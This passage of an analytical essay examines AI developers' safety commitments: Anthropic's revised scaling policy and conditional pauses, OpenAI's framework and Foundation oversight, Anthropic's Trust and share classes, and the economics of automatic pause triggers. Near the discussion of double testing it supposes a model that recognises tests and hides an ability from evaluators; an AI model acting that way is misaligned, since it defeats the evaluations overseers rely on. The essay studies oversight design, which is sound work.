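Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and ended the unconditional promise. Anthropic now divides its policy into plans it expects to carry out regardless of what others do, and recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic writes in version 3.4 that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". An appendix retains a duty to delay, which, when Anthropic is in the lead, lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". In April, Anthropic added that it remained free to pause in other circumstances, which it could already do without a policy.

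Anthropic's main reason is that the danger depends on what every developer does. If a careful company paused while others carried on, the developers "with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic says this looks likely enough to prepare for, but does not claim that it has happened.

The employee who led the rewrite defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, noting that Anthropic had always warned in the policy that it might revise its key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. But the employee accepts that people could easily have got the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", meaning that it could not revise those commitments, and that the company was responsible for that impression.

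Critics can answer that Anthropic withdrew the promise before it had faced the full consequences of keeping it. It knew in 2023 that it had competitors, and the point of promising in advance was to hold firm when they made stopping damaging to its business. Anthropic also argues as if those competitors' behaviour were fixed. A well-known company that stopped and published its reasons might persuade a government to act, or make it harder for a rival's board to carry on.

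Anthropic's argument is strongest against a long pause. If the company stopped for two years, it might fall so far behind that its views on safety no longer mattered. A promise to stop for a month while outsiders examined the evidence would have carried much less risk. Anthropic could have kept a short unconditional pause and made only longer ones depend on its rivals. The danger of falling behind does not seem to justify giving up the short pause as well.

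The new policy does require Anthropic to be more open when it justifies going ahead partly by pointing to the risks that rivals already create. It must then publish that reasoning, including how its safeguards compare with rivals' and what it has done to press for regulation. If the comparison is central to the decision, the board and the Trust must also approve it.

### Commitments that depend on rivals

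The appendix to Anthropic's policy contains a *conditional commitment*, a promise that applies only if competitors behave in a certain way. The table shows when Anthropic would have to delay a highly capable model.

| What the evidence shows | Must Anthropic delay? |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | Yes, until it can show that the risk is contained or it loses its lead |
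| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can show that the risk is contained | Yes, until its own safeguards are as good as theirs |
| At least one close competitor has weak safeguards | No |
| Too little evidence to tell | No clear duty; Anthropic uses its judgement |

The commitment therefore no longer applies in a close race with a careless rival, when a developer is probably most likely to rush a model. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing even then, but does not promise to.

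OpenAI's safeguards, by contrast, apply in full unless another developer produces a High or Critical system without comparable protections. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may relax them, provided that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

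OpenAI's text is stronger than Anthropic's when a company suspects a rival of cutting corners but cannot prove it. OpenAI's obligations would stay as they are because it has not confirmed its suspicion, while Anthropic would have no clear obligation to delay because it lacks strong evidence that every close competitor is careful. This kind of uncertainty will be common because companies keep most of their safety work secret.

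A weakness of this clause is that the least careful developer can set the minimum standard for the others. If a rival released a Critical model with almost no safeguards, OpenAI could reduce its own to slightly above the rival's level, as long as it judged that the overall risk would hardly change. That judgement would be easy to make, because a determined attacker could already use the rival's model. A third company with the same clause could then do the same, and both companies could truthfully say that their safeguards were stronger than the rival's. OpenAI also decides for itself whether it has confirmed the rival's conduct, though it must share information to support its claim that its own safeguards are better.

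Conditional promises can also leave every developer waiting. If each will slow down only after seeing strong evidence that the others are careful, none has to produce that evidence first. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a partial solution in which independent evaluators would work inside AI companies, the industry would coordinate its pace, and governments would cooperate globally. Anthropic committed unilaterally to the evaluators. The evaluators would not slow any developer down by themselves, but they could supply some of the evidence that Anthropic's other promises depend on.

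Anthropic took the same position with investors. Zvi Mowshowitz, who read its draft share prospectus for his newsletter thezvi, concludes that the company will accept evaluators but will slow down only together with the rest of the industry. By his account, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company warns that it will lose to rivals if it fails to do so. That ability is close to the one that defines a highly capable model, so the threshold at which Anthropic might have to delay is also a commercial goal. The company will have to decide whether it has crossed that threshold while its investors are hoping that it has.

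### Promises and later conduct

A policy records what a company promises, and companies have done both more and less than their policies prescribe. In 2026, Anthropic postponed the early training of new advanced models by six weeks, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that draws on TechCrunch. Anthropic's policy did not clearly require the delay, and the company said the decision was unrelated to any safety incident. OpenAI's framework prescribes a full halt for a Critical model, but in August, when the company thought that Astra might be Critical, it let some Astra training continue under stricter security and kept a significant number of other tasks on hold.

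Developers can also scale back their public pledges. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September to match Anthropic's offer of evaluators with the same access as employees. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside groups: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo's team of six will work inside the company for four months. OpenAI can ask the team to remove confidential information from its reports, but cannot request removals merely because a finding is unfavourable. Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, but argued that they fall short of the access Altman had promised. OpenAI presented them as fulfilling a different commitment, made under a voluntary White House accord.

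### Limits shared by the whole industry

Shared limits would remove much of the need for promises about rivals. InfoCom reported in December that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had proposed common limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before a model passed each limit. The first limit would focus on whether people can still monitor models, because OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as models improve. The limits could rise as trust in safety methods grew. OpenAI did not specify who would enforce them.

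To decide where a model stands, OpenAI favours *perplexity*, together with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. If the model gives the pieces that actually follow probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, its perplexity is

exp(−(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*)

A model that gave every correct piece a probability of one in eight would score 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely options. Lower scores are better. The measure takes little computing power and changes smoothly as models improve, which makes it attractive for setting a threshold.

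OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity scores are hard to compare between companies. They depend on the test text and on how each developer divides it into pieces. He also accepts that perplexity misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, so a model could become much more dangerous without its score changing. OpenAI published its own models' scores, but outsiders can't check them because it calculated them with internal code. A limit based on perplexity would need a common test run by someone other than the developer.

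At an AI summit held by governments in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk. They promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the threshold. The promise made no exception for cases where a less careful rival went ahead. But each company chose its own threshold, and nobody could enforce the agreement. Its most visible result was that more companies published safety frameworks.

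The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires developers who sign its safety and security chapter to define in advance which risks they will accept. They may proceed with development or release only if they judge that a model's risks are acceptable. They still write the thresholds themselves, but they have to show their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. Signing is voluntary and Meta refused, but the underlying duties in the EU's AI Act still apply to it. The Act set August 2026 as the date from which the European Commission could impose fines for breaking them.

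GovAI notes that the companies' frameworks served as a foundation for the AI Act and for laws in California and New York. These laws therefore share some of the frameworks' weaknesses, above all the reliance on developers to choose their own limits. Unlike the voluntary policies, they allow someone outside the company to punish a breach.

Agreement between countries is much further off. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the London think tank Chatham House, argues that competition makes binding global limits almost impossible for now. The United States sees no reason to restrain its own companies through a treaty, and China cannot accept inspections that would expose confidential models. The paper predicts an opening only after a crisis, such as a financial collapse caused by AI or a loss of control over a system. It notes that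 the Chernobyl disaster led to new nuclear safety rules, and the financial crisis of 2007–08 to stricter international standards for banks.

They therefore want governments to draft treaties now, with red lines already agreed, and present them when a crisis makes signing possible. National AI safety institutes would get formal powers to respond to emergencies. Governments would also decide in advance which conditions trigger their own emergency powers, subject to democratic oversight, and would invest in technical means of shutting models down.

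This would spare negotiators from inventing rules during an emergency and let them argue about a red line before anyone knew which country or company would cross it first. But a treaty signed only after a disaster cannot prevent it, and some of the harms that developers' thresholds cover, such as a pandemic caused by an engineered virus, could kill millions before anyone signed. The domestic powers seem more promising in this respect, because a government could set them to trigger at an early warning and use them without waiting for other countries to agree.

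## Who can veto, remove or amend at OpenAI and Anthropic

Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, have some power over the company. In October 2025 their attorneys general let it restructure only after it accepted 20 conditions, several of which protect the powers of its nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation. Anthropic has no parent and relies on a trust that elects most of its directors and, since the company sold shares to the public in November 2026, on a special share that its founders control.

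These mission guardians have authority over the executives who apply the safety frameworks. They can choose directors, and a committee of the Foundation can stop a release. The protection this gives depends on who can remove the guardians or change their powers, and on whether anyone can make them act.

### What the Foundation controls at OpenAI

The restructuring turned OpenAI's business into a PBC. Under the memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) agreed with OpenAI, the Foundation holds special Class N shares in the PBC. As long as it keeps these shares, its board has the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors and can also remove them. The nonprofit's directors had used their power over management in November 2023 to dismiss Sam Altman, who returned within days.

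Other shareholders can remove directors too. *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), from Not For Private Gain, a campaign that had opposed OpenAI's original plan, explains that this takes a two-thirds vote and that they can remove at most a third of the board in any twelve months. The Foundation owned 26% of the common stock at the time, so if it opposed a removal, about nine-tenths of the remaining shares would have to vote in favour. Investors could therefore, with difficulty, remove a director they thought too cautious, but the Foundation would choose the replacement.

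A bigger weakness is that the two boards have almost the same members. When the restructuring took effect, only one Foundation director was not also on the PBC's board. To remove PBC directors, those who serve on both boards would have to dismiss themselves or their closest colleagues. The attorneys general tried to reduce the problem by requiring annual training on the directors' separate duties and a second Foundation-only director within a year. In September 2026, about a month before the deadline, Not For Private Gain (2026) found that OpenAI had not yet named that director. The two directors it added in July joined both boards, and both run companies that are significant OpenAI customers.

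The Foundation also has a financial reason to want fast growth, because it will receive additional shares if the PBC's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain warns that this could bias decisions about releasing models. The Foundation would spend the proceeds on charitable work, so its directors might believe that a risky release served the mission.

### The committee that can halt a release

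The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require OpenAI to add safeguards to a model or halt its release, even if the model is within the company's own risk thresholds. It can therefore stop a release that the chief executive has approved under the Preparedness Framework.

The committee's power over training is less clear, which matters if a model is already dangerous in training. The committee oversees safety in both "model development and deployment", but the strongest measure in the memorandum is halting a release. The details are in a board resolution of September 2024 and a contract between the Foundation and the PBC, and OpenAI has published neither.

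On safety and security issues, OpenAI's charter requires the PBC's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The same rule applies to everything the committee's members decide in that role. But OpenAI has not publicly explained what it counts as a safety or security issue, and Not For Private Gain criticises the rule for not expressly covering other conflicts between profit and mission, such as lobbying.

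The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board but not the PBC's. He may attend every meeting of the PBC's board and its committees, and he receives the information its directors regularly receive. In May 2026 he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had formally requested two delays. He said its requests for more data had also delayed other models, and he recalled no pushback.

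His testimony partly answers a criticism from Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Weissman had called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The committee evidently does more than approve whatever it receives. But OpenAI has not disclosed which models it delayed, for how long or why. A delay that nobody resisted is also weaker evidence of independence than one imposed over executives' objections, because the company may have been willing to wait anyway.

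The committee's members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that they have any dedicated staff. The Foundation could change this without the PBC's agreement. The PBC must supply the staff and resources that the Foundation reasonably needs, free of charge, and the Foundation's board settles any disagreement about what is reasonable. The Foundation's failure to build up the committee may reflect how its directors see their role. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the PBC is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization".

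### Who must agree, and who must know

Under the memorandum, some later changes need the Foundation's written approval, and some require notice to California's attorney general before the Foundation agrees to them.

| Proposed change | Foundation's role | Notice to the attorney general |
|---|---|---|
| Change of control of the PBC | Must consent | At least 21 days |
| New mission for the PBC | Must approve in writing | At least 21 days |
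| Loss of the Foundation's sole right to appoint directors | Must consent | At least 21 days |
| Moving either headquarters out of California | Must consent | At least 21 days |
| New governance guidelines for the PBC | Must approve in writing | None specified |
| Material change to the safety committee's authority | Its board grants the authority | In advance, with no minimum |
| Material change to the contract behind the committee's approval right | Is a party to the contract | A copy, "promptly" |

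The 21-day notice period begins only when the attorney general has received all the material facts, so an incomplete notice does not start it. He may hire experts to examine the transaction at the Foundation's expense. But the memorandum gives him no power to forbid it, so if he objects, he has 21 days to persuade OpenAI or prepare a court case.

According to Not For Private Gain, Delaware secured the same notice period for everything except a headquarters move. The summary in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) refers more loosely to advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance".

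The committee's power to halt a release is less protected than the Foundation's shares. Under the memorandum's wording, the Foundation's board could narrow the committee's authority the day after telling the attorney general it planned to. A minimum notice period of 21 days would have been easy to add, and the committee is the part of the structure most likely to matter in an emergency.

The Foundation's board can also give up its Class N shares, which would end its control. This would almost certainly count as a change of control and require 21 days' notice. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that these shares and the committee's rights will survive the company's planned flotation.

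The memorandum is much harder to change than a safety framework. It can end only if OpenAI and the attorney general both agree in writing.

### Anthropic's Trust as designed in 2023

Anthropic presented its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 as an experiment in corporate governance. Five trustees with no financial stake in the company would hold a special class of stock, Class T, which let them elect and remove some of its directors. Anthropic's board chose the first trustees. They would serve one-year terms and elect their own successors after consulting the company. The number of directors they could elect would rise from one of five to two and then, within four years, to a majority of three.

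The trustees cannot veto a model's release. They also cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes in its account of the 2026 prospectus. They would have to replace enough directors to get a board willing to do so. The 2023 design also entitled them to notice of certain major corporate actions, but that notice does not let them block those actions.

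The *Responsible Scaling Policy* gives the Trust a more direct say over some highly capable models, but that say is less secure because the board only has to consult the Trust before amending the policy.

The trustees' legal purpose is to ensure that Anthropic balances its stockholders' financial interests against its public mission and the interests of people its conduct affects. OpenAI's safety committee, by contrast, may consider only the mission. A trustee who declined to act against a profitable but risky model could therefore defend that choice as a reasonable balance more easily than a committee member could.

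The lawyers who helped to design the arrangement, Morley, Berger and Simmerman, in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, described three ways to make a material change to it:

- The trustees and the stockholders could agree on the change.
- The trustees and the directors could agree on it, but only until the trustees gained the power to elect a majority of the board.
- A supermajority of stockholders could make the change without the trustees' consent.

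The time limit on the second route makes sense because, without it, trustees who had chosen most of the directors would need agreement only from people they could remove.

Anthropic called the third route a "failsafe" that let a supermajority of investors undo the arrangement if the trustees behaved badly or the experiment failed. The required supermajority would rise as the Trust's power grew, because Anthropic expected that it would have more experience by then and that the stakes would be higher. Neither the company nor its lawyers gave the percentages in their 2023 descriptions, although these determined how secure the Trust was. The trustees would have had to keep a few large investors content if those investors could reach the threshold together, but the failsafe would hardly have constrained the trustees if it required almost every stockholder.

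The failsafe also shows why an amendment rule for a mission guardian is hard to write. Anthropic wanted to be able to correct a mistaken design, but the people most likely to call it mistaken were the shareholders whose returns the Trust might reduce.

### Five classes of share

By February 2026 the Trust had the right to elect four of Anthropic's seven directors, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). The charter for the November IPO kept that majority and divided the company's stock into five classes. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that only one class was for sale to the public.

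| Class | Main holders | Votes on general matters | Claim on profits | Particular role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and founders | 49.9% in total | Yes | Ordinary shares, with one vote each |
| E | Employees other than the seven founders | None | No | Votes on a few special matters |
| F | Founder LLC, which the seven founders control | 50.1% | No | Decides three board seats |
| N | Business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes | Investment without general voting power |
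| T | The Trust | None | No | Elects four of the seven directors |

Anthropic's Class N stock carries no vote on general matters, whereas OpenAI's Class N carries the power to appoint directors. Amazon held 14.6% of Anthropic's stock after the offering and Google held 13.4%, so investors with more than a quarter of the company cannot vote on general matters.

The single Class F share keeps its 50.1% of the vote however many Class A shares Anthropic issues. The founders direct it by majority, so any four of the seven can decide how it is voted, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. The number needed will fall as founders leave, because only continuing founders have a vote, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. If only three founders remained, two of them would control a majority of the general vote. The founders also own about 1.7 billion Class A shares, including certain stock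 options, which adds to their voting power.

An early draft of Anthropic's prospectus described the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. Because public investors cannot vote them down, the founders have more freedom than most executives to put safety ahead of profit, but also to put growth ahead of safety.

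The Trust has four board seats to the founders' three, but one of its four choices also needs the consent of the board's nominating committee. Nasdaq normally expects such committees to be independent of management. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic is exempt because the Trust's power makes it a "controlled company", and that it has used the exemption to give a committee seat to Daniela Amodei, its president and one of the seven founders.

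The Trust can therefore fill only three of the seven seats on its own, the same number as the founders. Daniela Amodei may not be able to block a candidate alone, but if the committee withheld its consent and the seventh seat stayed empty, the board could split three to three in a crucial vote.

### When the founders leave

Under the charter, the founders' control can also end automatically. If fewer than three founders remain for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins. When it ends, Anthropic redeems the Class F and Class E shares, and the founders and employees lose their special votes.

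Suppose a fifth founder leaves on 1 January 2030, so that two remain. The 90 days end on 31 March, and the transition runs until late June 2031. Until then the Class F share presumably keeps its votes, and the two founders would have to agree on how to use them. If one of them also left, a single person could direct 50.1% of the general vote for more than a year.

Once the Class F share is gone, the Trust still elects most of the directors. Class A shareholders then hold the entire general vote and can elect the other three. The board has three groups of similar size with staggered three-year terms, so shareholders could not replace all three of their directors at one annual meeting. This makes the Trust the strongest body in the company, though Mowshowitz argues in thezvi that it looks well suited to corporate governance but not to AI safety. Its trustees might run an orderly succession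 well and still lack the expertise or inclination to challenge a technical judgement about a dangerous model.

Anthropic has also allowed for the Class T share to end, and told investors that such provisions "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". Even if the share passed to someone with no commitment to the mission, directors would still have to follow the charter's provisions on public benefit. But a duty to balance profit and mission protects the mission much less than a body that can remove directors for neglecting it. If the share ceased to exist, the Trust's four seats would presumably go to the general vote. The founders would then choose the whole board if they still had their Class F share; otherwise public shareholders would.

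### Who can overrule the Trust now

Mowshowitz concludes from the October filing that the founders, together with the employees, can overrule the Trust. That would explain why Anthropic created Class E, which has no economic value and votes only on special matters. Employees receive these votes almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity, so those with the most votes have given up some of their personal interest in a high share price. But they still work for the founders and may hesitate to oppose them in a dispute with the Trust.

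This is compatible with reports that the Trust controls the board. The Trust can elect and remove most of the directors, but other people may be able to change its powers.

Outside investors have almost certainly lost the independent power they had in 2023. All Class A shares together carry 49.9% of the general vote, so their holders could not reach even a simple majority without the founders. The founders would start with more than half, so if changing the Trust took 75% of the general vote, they would need about half of the Class A votes.

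That calculation assumes that the Class F share counts in the vote. The charter could instead require the separate consent of Class A holders, which would let investors veto changes to the Trust but not end it by themselves. Only the charter's exact wording can settle this, along with how large a majority founders and employees need. The Trust is fairly secure if they need 90% of employees' votes, but if a bare majority is enough, it can resist the founders only as long as the staff support it.

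The flotation therefore made the people who run the company, rather than investors, the main threat to the Trust, which is supposed to check their decisions. In 2023 the Trust's designers had given investors a way to protect their returns from the trustees. Investors might be able to use a stockholder route again after the Class F and Class E shares disappear, if the charter still contains one.

### Who can go to court

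The attorneys general of Delaware and California are the most important enforcers at OpenAI. Under Delaware law, the state's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". *The end of OpenAI's nonprofit era* explains that both states let the restructuring proceed on condition that OpenAI kept its promises, and reserved the right to go to court if it did not. Disputes under the California memorandum go to the Superior Court in San Francisco.

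They can also act if the Foundation's directors neglect their duty to the mission. Not For Private Gain argues that, in principle, this includes the safety committee allowing a dangerous release for commercial reasons. But an attorney general would first have to learn of the danger. California's officials can meet members of a Foundation committee twice a year and senior PBC executives quarterly. OpenAI could release a model between meetings, and a later lawsuit could not retrieve files that someone had already copied.

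Private citizens have far less power, because charity law generally leaves enforcement to the state, with narrow exceptions for people who have a special interest. The memorandum also applies only to its two parties, so employees and members of the public cannot sue under it.

Elon Musk's lawsuit tested how far a private plaintiff could get. Musk, a co-founder and early funder of OpenAI, accused its leaders of abandoning the charitable purpose for which he had given the money. The case reached trial, but the verdict in May 2026 went against him. Few other plaintiffs would have his resources or his connection to the founding promises. Musk also runs a competing AI company, which shows another problem with relying on private enforcement, because people who can afford to sue may have their own reasons for wanting to stop a rival.

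The verdict decided Musk's claims and left the attorneys general free to enforce the conditions they had negotiated in 2025. The trial also produced testimony from Kolter and Taylor. Without the lawsuit, the public might never have learned that the safety committee had asked for delays.

Under Anthropic's 2023 design, the company itself and groups of stockholders who had owned enough stock for long enough could enforce the Trust. The Trust is a *purpose trust*, which serves a stated aim and has no particular beneficiaries who could sue. Anthropic's lawyers based these enforcement rights on a Delaware statute for non-charitable purpose trusts, so no attorney general supervises the Trust the way Delaware's attorney general supervises the OpenAI Foundation. Because only the company and stockholders can sue, a complaint that the trustees were too cautious is more likely than one that they failed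 to stop a dangerous model.

Delaware law also lets shareholders sue the directors of a PBC for failing to balance profit against the mission. In a listed company, they need to own 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offer price of $83, that is about 24,000 shares, which a small foundation or a group of investors could buy. But the directors would usually win if they had informed themselves, had no conflict of interest and had made a decision that some person of sound judgement might approve. Such a suit might force a board to explain itself but would rarely change a decision about a model.

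### Powers without a duty to act

No published clause at either company requires an oversight body to act when a model crosses a stated red line. OpenAI's safety committee has the "authority" to halt a release, and Anthropic's trustees can replace directors. Neither body has to meet within a set time, rule on particular evidence or give reasons for not acting.

Both have general duties that could become relevant. The Foundation's directors must act in support of the mission, and the trustees must use their powers for the Trust's purpose. In an extreme case, an attorney general might persuade a court that the Foundation could fulfil its duty only by halting a release. But the directors could answer that they had considered the danger and judged the safeguards adequate, and the judge would have no agreed threshold for testing that answer.

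OpenAI comes closer to a proper trigger for releases. The contract between the Foundation and the PBC is supposed to give the safety committee an "effective approval right" over the PBC's safety and security actions. If that means the PBC cannot release a model until the committee approves it, the model stays on hold when the committee doesn't respond. This would be a better default than the one in Turner's Framework, where a contract goes through if the reviewers don't respond. The committee could still approve a model that had crossed a red line, and nothing published requires it to act on a model that is still in training.

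Anthropic has shown that it can write a precise trigger. Its charter specifies the number of founders, the days that must pass and what happens to their shares, and control then moves without a further decision. Danger from a model is harder to measure than the departure of a founder, so an automatic transfer of control might be unwise. But Anthropic could require the Trust to vote within 14 days of any finding that a model had crossed a threshold, with development on hold until the vote. The trustees could still vote to let the work continue.

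## What theory and experiments say about automatic triggers

A trustee with the power to act against a dangerous model can also choose to do nothing, and an automatic trigger removes that choice. Economists have explained why an organisation might want to remove it, and have tested automatic triggers in the laboratory. Banks have written such triggers into bonds worth billions. On the whole, this work supports automatic pauses much more strongly than automatic closures, because every trigger sometimes goes off by mistake and a mistaken pause does far less damage than a mistaken closure.

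### Why people abandon good plans

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that a government can do worse by choosing the best policy at each moment than by sticking to a rule. One of their examples is a flood plain where nobody ought to build. People build there anyway because they foresee that, once the houses exist, the government's best choice will be to protect them with dams and levees.

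Suppose, for illustration, that living on the plain is worth 3 to residents, floods would do 15 in damage to them, and levees that prevent the damage cost 10. Once the houses are there, the government is better off building the levees. Expecting this, residents move in, and society ends up 7 worse off than if the plain had stayed empty. If the government could bind itself never to build levees, residents would lose 12 overall by moving in, so they would stay away.

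The government in this example goes wrong because it decides after people have built, when its decision can no longer influence them, even though it isn't weak or short-sighted and its aims never change. In a review written 25 years later, Stokey (2003) found the result surprising because it holds even in a society of identical households, where nobody's goals conflict.

An AI developer's investors and customers are in a similar position to the house-builders. If they expect the company to release its next model whatever the tests show, they will pay for data centres and design products around it, and stopping will then hurt many more people. If they believed the company would stop, some would hold back, and stopping would do less harm. A promise to stop can therefore be useful before anything triggers it, but only if outsiders believe it.

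Thomas Schelling, another economist, had argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a negotiator who has visibly given up the power to make concessions may get better terms than one who is free to yield. Similarly, a company that could not release a model could more easily refuse an impatient investor. But the constraint would not deter a rival from using the stop to get ahead, and Anthropic now makes its own promise depend on what rivals do.

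Kydland and Prescott recommended simple rules, so that it would be "obvious when a policymaker deviates", and wanted them to be slow to change except in emergencies. They suggested that new rules on government spending and the money supply might take effect only after two years. An AI developer could adopt a one-sided version, in which stricter clauses applied at once and looser ones only after several months. It could hardly copy the exception for emergencies, because trigger clauses are meant to bind the developer in emergencies.

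Their argument also depends on someone being able to work out in advance which rule will perform well. They thought economists did not yet understand business cycles well enough to steer the economy, and preferred a steady policy in the meantime. AI developers know even less about the dangers they are trying to prevent, but they do not agree on whether a steady policy would mean continuing to build or waiting.

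### When everyone gains from a waiver

A promise also needs someone who will enforce it. Suppose a laboratory promises its largest investor that it will withdraw any model that crosses a red line, and only the investor can enforce the promise. When a model crosses the line, withdrawing it would cost the laboratory 30 and the investor 20, while the danger falls on the public. The two would agree to waive the clause because both do better without it. A heavier penalty would not change this, because the laboratory would withdraw the model to avoid paying, and the investor would still lose 20 by enforcing the clause. OpenAI and Microsoft have likewise agreed to waive a clause in their contract.

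Suppose a charity can also enforce the promise, and would regard a waiver as a loss of 200 to the people it serves. The laboratory and the investor cannot compensate it, because the waiver is worth only 50 to them together. If the charity put the loss at 10, or badly needed money, they could buy its consent. The clause therefore lasts only if someone who can enforce it would lose more from a waiver than the others can offer.

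The OpenAI Foundation only partly passes this test because it has a duty to the mission but also gains when the company's shares rise in value. An attorney general owns no shares in the company and cannot sell a waiver.

Waivers can also be useful, because a clause that nobody could waive would keep a badly chosen threshold in force forever. Requiring consent from someone who represents the people in danger makes more sense than forbidding waivers.

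### How many alarms justify a shutdown

Even a clause that everyone honours can do harm if the test that triggers it is often wrong. In this invented example, a developer's models actually cross a red line in 2% of reviews. The developer's test detects 90% of these crossings and gives a false alarm in 5% of the other reviews.

In 10,000 reviews there would be 200 real crossings, and the test would catch 180 of them. The other 9,800 reviews would produce 490 false alarms, so only 180 of the 670 alarms, or 27%, would be real. If the developer ran a second, independent test of the same accuracy, both tests would give an alarm for 162 real crossings and about 25 harmless models, so a double alarm would have an 87% chance of being real. But a developer that waited for both alarms would miss 19% of real crossings, compared with 10% using one test.

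Whether a 27% chance is high enough to act on depends on what each mistake costs. Suppose that ignoring a real danger costs 100, a mistaken pause costs 1 and a mistaken wind-down costs 20. A pause averts half the harm from a real danger, and a wind-down averts all of it. Taking the right action costs nothing in itself. If *p* is the chance that the danger is real, the expected costs are:

- carrying on: 100*p*
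- pausing: 50*p* + (1 − *p*)
- winding down: 20(1 − *p*)

Pausing has a lower expected loss than carrying on if 50*p* + 1 − *p* < 100*p*, which simplifies to *p* > 1/51, or about 2%. Winding down has a lower expected loss than pausing if 20 − 20*p* < 49*p* + 1, which simplifies to *p* > 19/69, or about 28%.

| Test results so far | Chance that the danger is real | Cost of carrying on | Cost of pausing | Cost of winding down |
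|---|---|---|---|---|
| One clear | 0.2% | 0.2 | 1.1 | 20.0 |
| One alarm | 27% | 26.9 | 14.2 | 14.6 |
| One alarm, then one clear | 3.7% | 3.7 | 2.8 | 19.3 |
| Two alarms | 87% | 86.9 | 43.6 | 2.6 |

The developer should therefore pause after one alarm and wind down only if a second test confirms it. If the second test is clear, the clause should keep the pause in place, because the chance is still 3.7%, above the 2% threshold. Another clear result would lower the chance to 0.4%, and work could resume.

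Over 10,000 reviews, never acting would lead to losses of 20,000. Winding down at the first alarm would lead to losses of 11,800, mostly from closing harmless programmes. Pausing at the first alarm and never testing again would lead to losses of 11,490. Taking the two steps in order would reduce losses to about 3,900, provided the second result came quickly. More than half of those remaining losses would come from the 20 crossings that the first test missed, so improving that test would be worth more than adding a third test.

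This is a strong argument for escalation in steps, but it depends on the second test being independent. Suppose both tests use similar questions, so half of the models that wrongly set off the first also set off the second. Only 40% of double alarms would then be real, and most of the resulting closures would be mistakes. For AI, a bigger worry is probably that both tests would miss the same ability. A model that recognised tests and hid an ability from one might hide it from the other too, so passing both would be little more reassuring than passing one.

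Escalation also fails if there is no time for the second test. If every real danger struck during the pause before the second result, the two-step rule would cost about 12,000, slightly more than winding down at the first alarm. A developer should therefore prepare the second test in advance and pause while it checks an alarm. OpenAI expects its staff to do roughly the same when monitoring software detects a likely security breach.

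The thresholds depend heavily on the estimated harm, so people who agree on a test result can still disagree about closing a programme. If ignoring a real danger did 1,000 units of harm instead of 100, winding down would beat pausing once the probability of danger exceeded about 4%, and a single alarm would justify closure. Someone who thinks AI could kill most of humanity would estimate the harm as far higher. But if rivals would cause half the harm anyway, a wind-down would avert no more harm than a pause, and the greater loss from closing would never be justified.

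Nobody can estimate an AI developer's real error rates or the resulting losses this precisely. A pause that causes little disruption remains the best response to one alarm across a wide range of plausible numbers, whereas whether closure is justified depends on almost every assumption. It is therefore reasonable to make the pause automatic and leave closure to a body that must decide by a deadline.

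### Triggers that disturb their own measure

The calculation so far assumes that a trigger doesn't affect what it measures. Research on contingent convertible bonds, bank bonds that can turn into shares, has examined what happens if it does. Triggers based on a bank's capital rely on its accounts, which describe the past. Davis, Korenok and Prescott (2013), in *An Experimental Analysis of Contingent Capital with Market-Price Triggers*, note that the United States has had an accounting-based trigger system for banks since 1991. Failed banks were still very expensive to resolve after the 2008 crisis, partly because the accounts lagged behind the banks' actual condition.

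Some economists therefore proposed using the bank's share price as the trigger, because it reflects what traders expect. But traders also anticipate the conversion that the price would trigger. Sundaresan and Wang (2010) argued in *On the Design of Contingent Capital with Market Trigger* that a price trigger could leave the shares with no single correct price.

Suppose that the bonds convert if the share price falls below $5, and that conversion takes $2 from the value of each existing share. A share is worth $5.50 without conversion. If traders expect no conversion, they pay $5.50 and the bonds don't convert. If they expect conversion, they pay $3.50, which triggers it. Either expectation is self-fulfilling, so a healthy bank's bonds might convert simply because traders thought they would.

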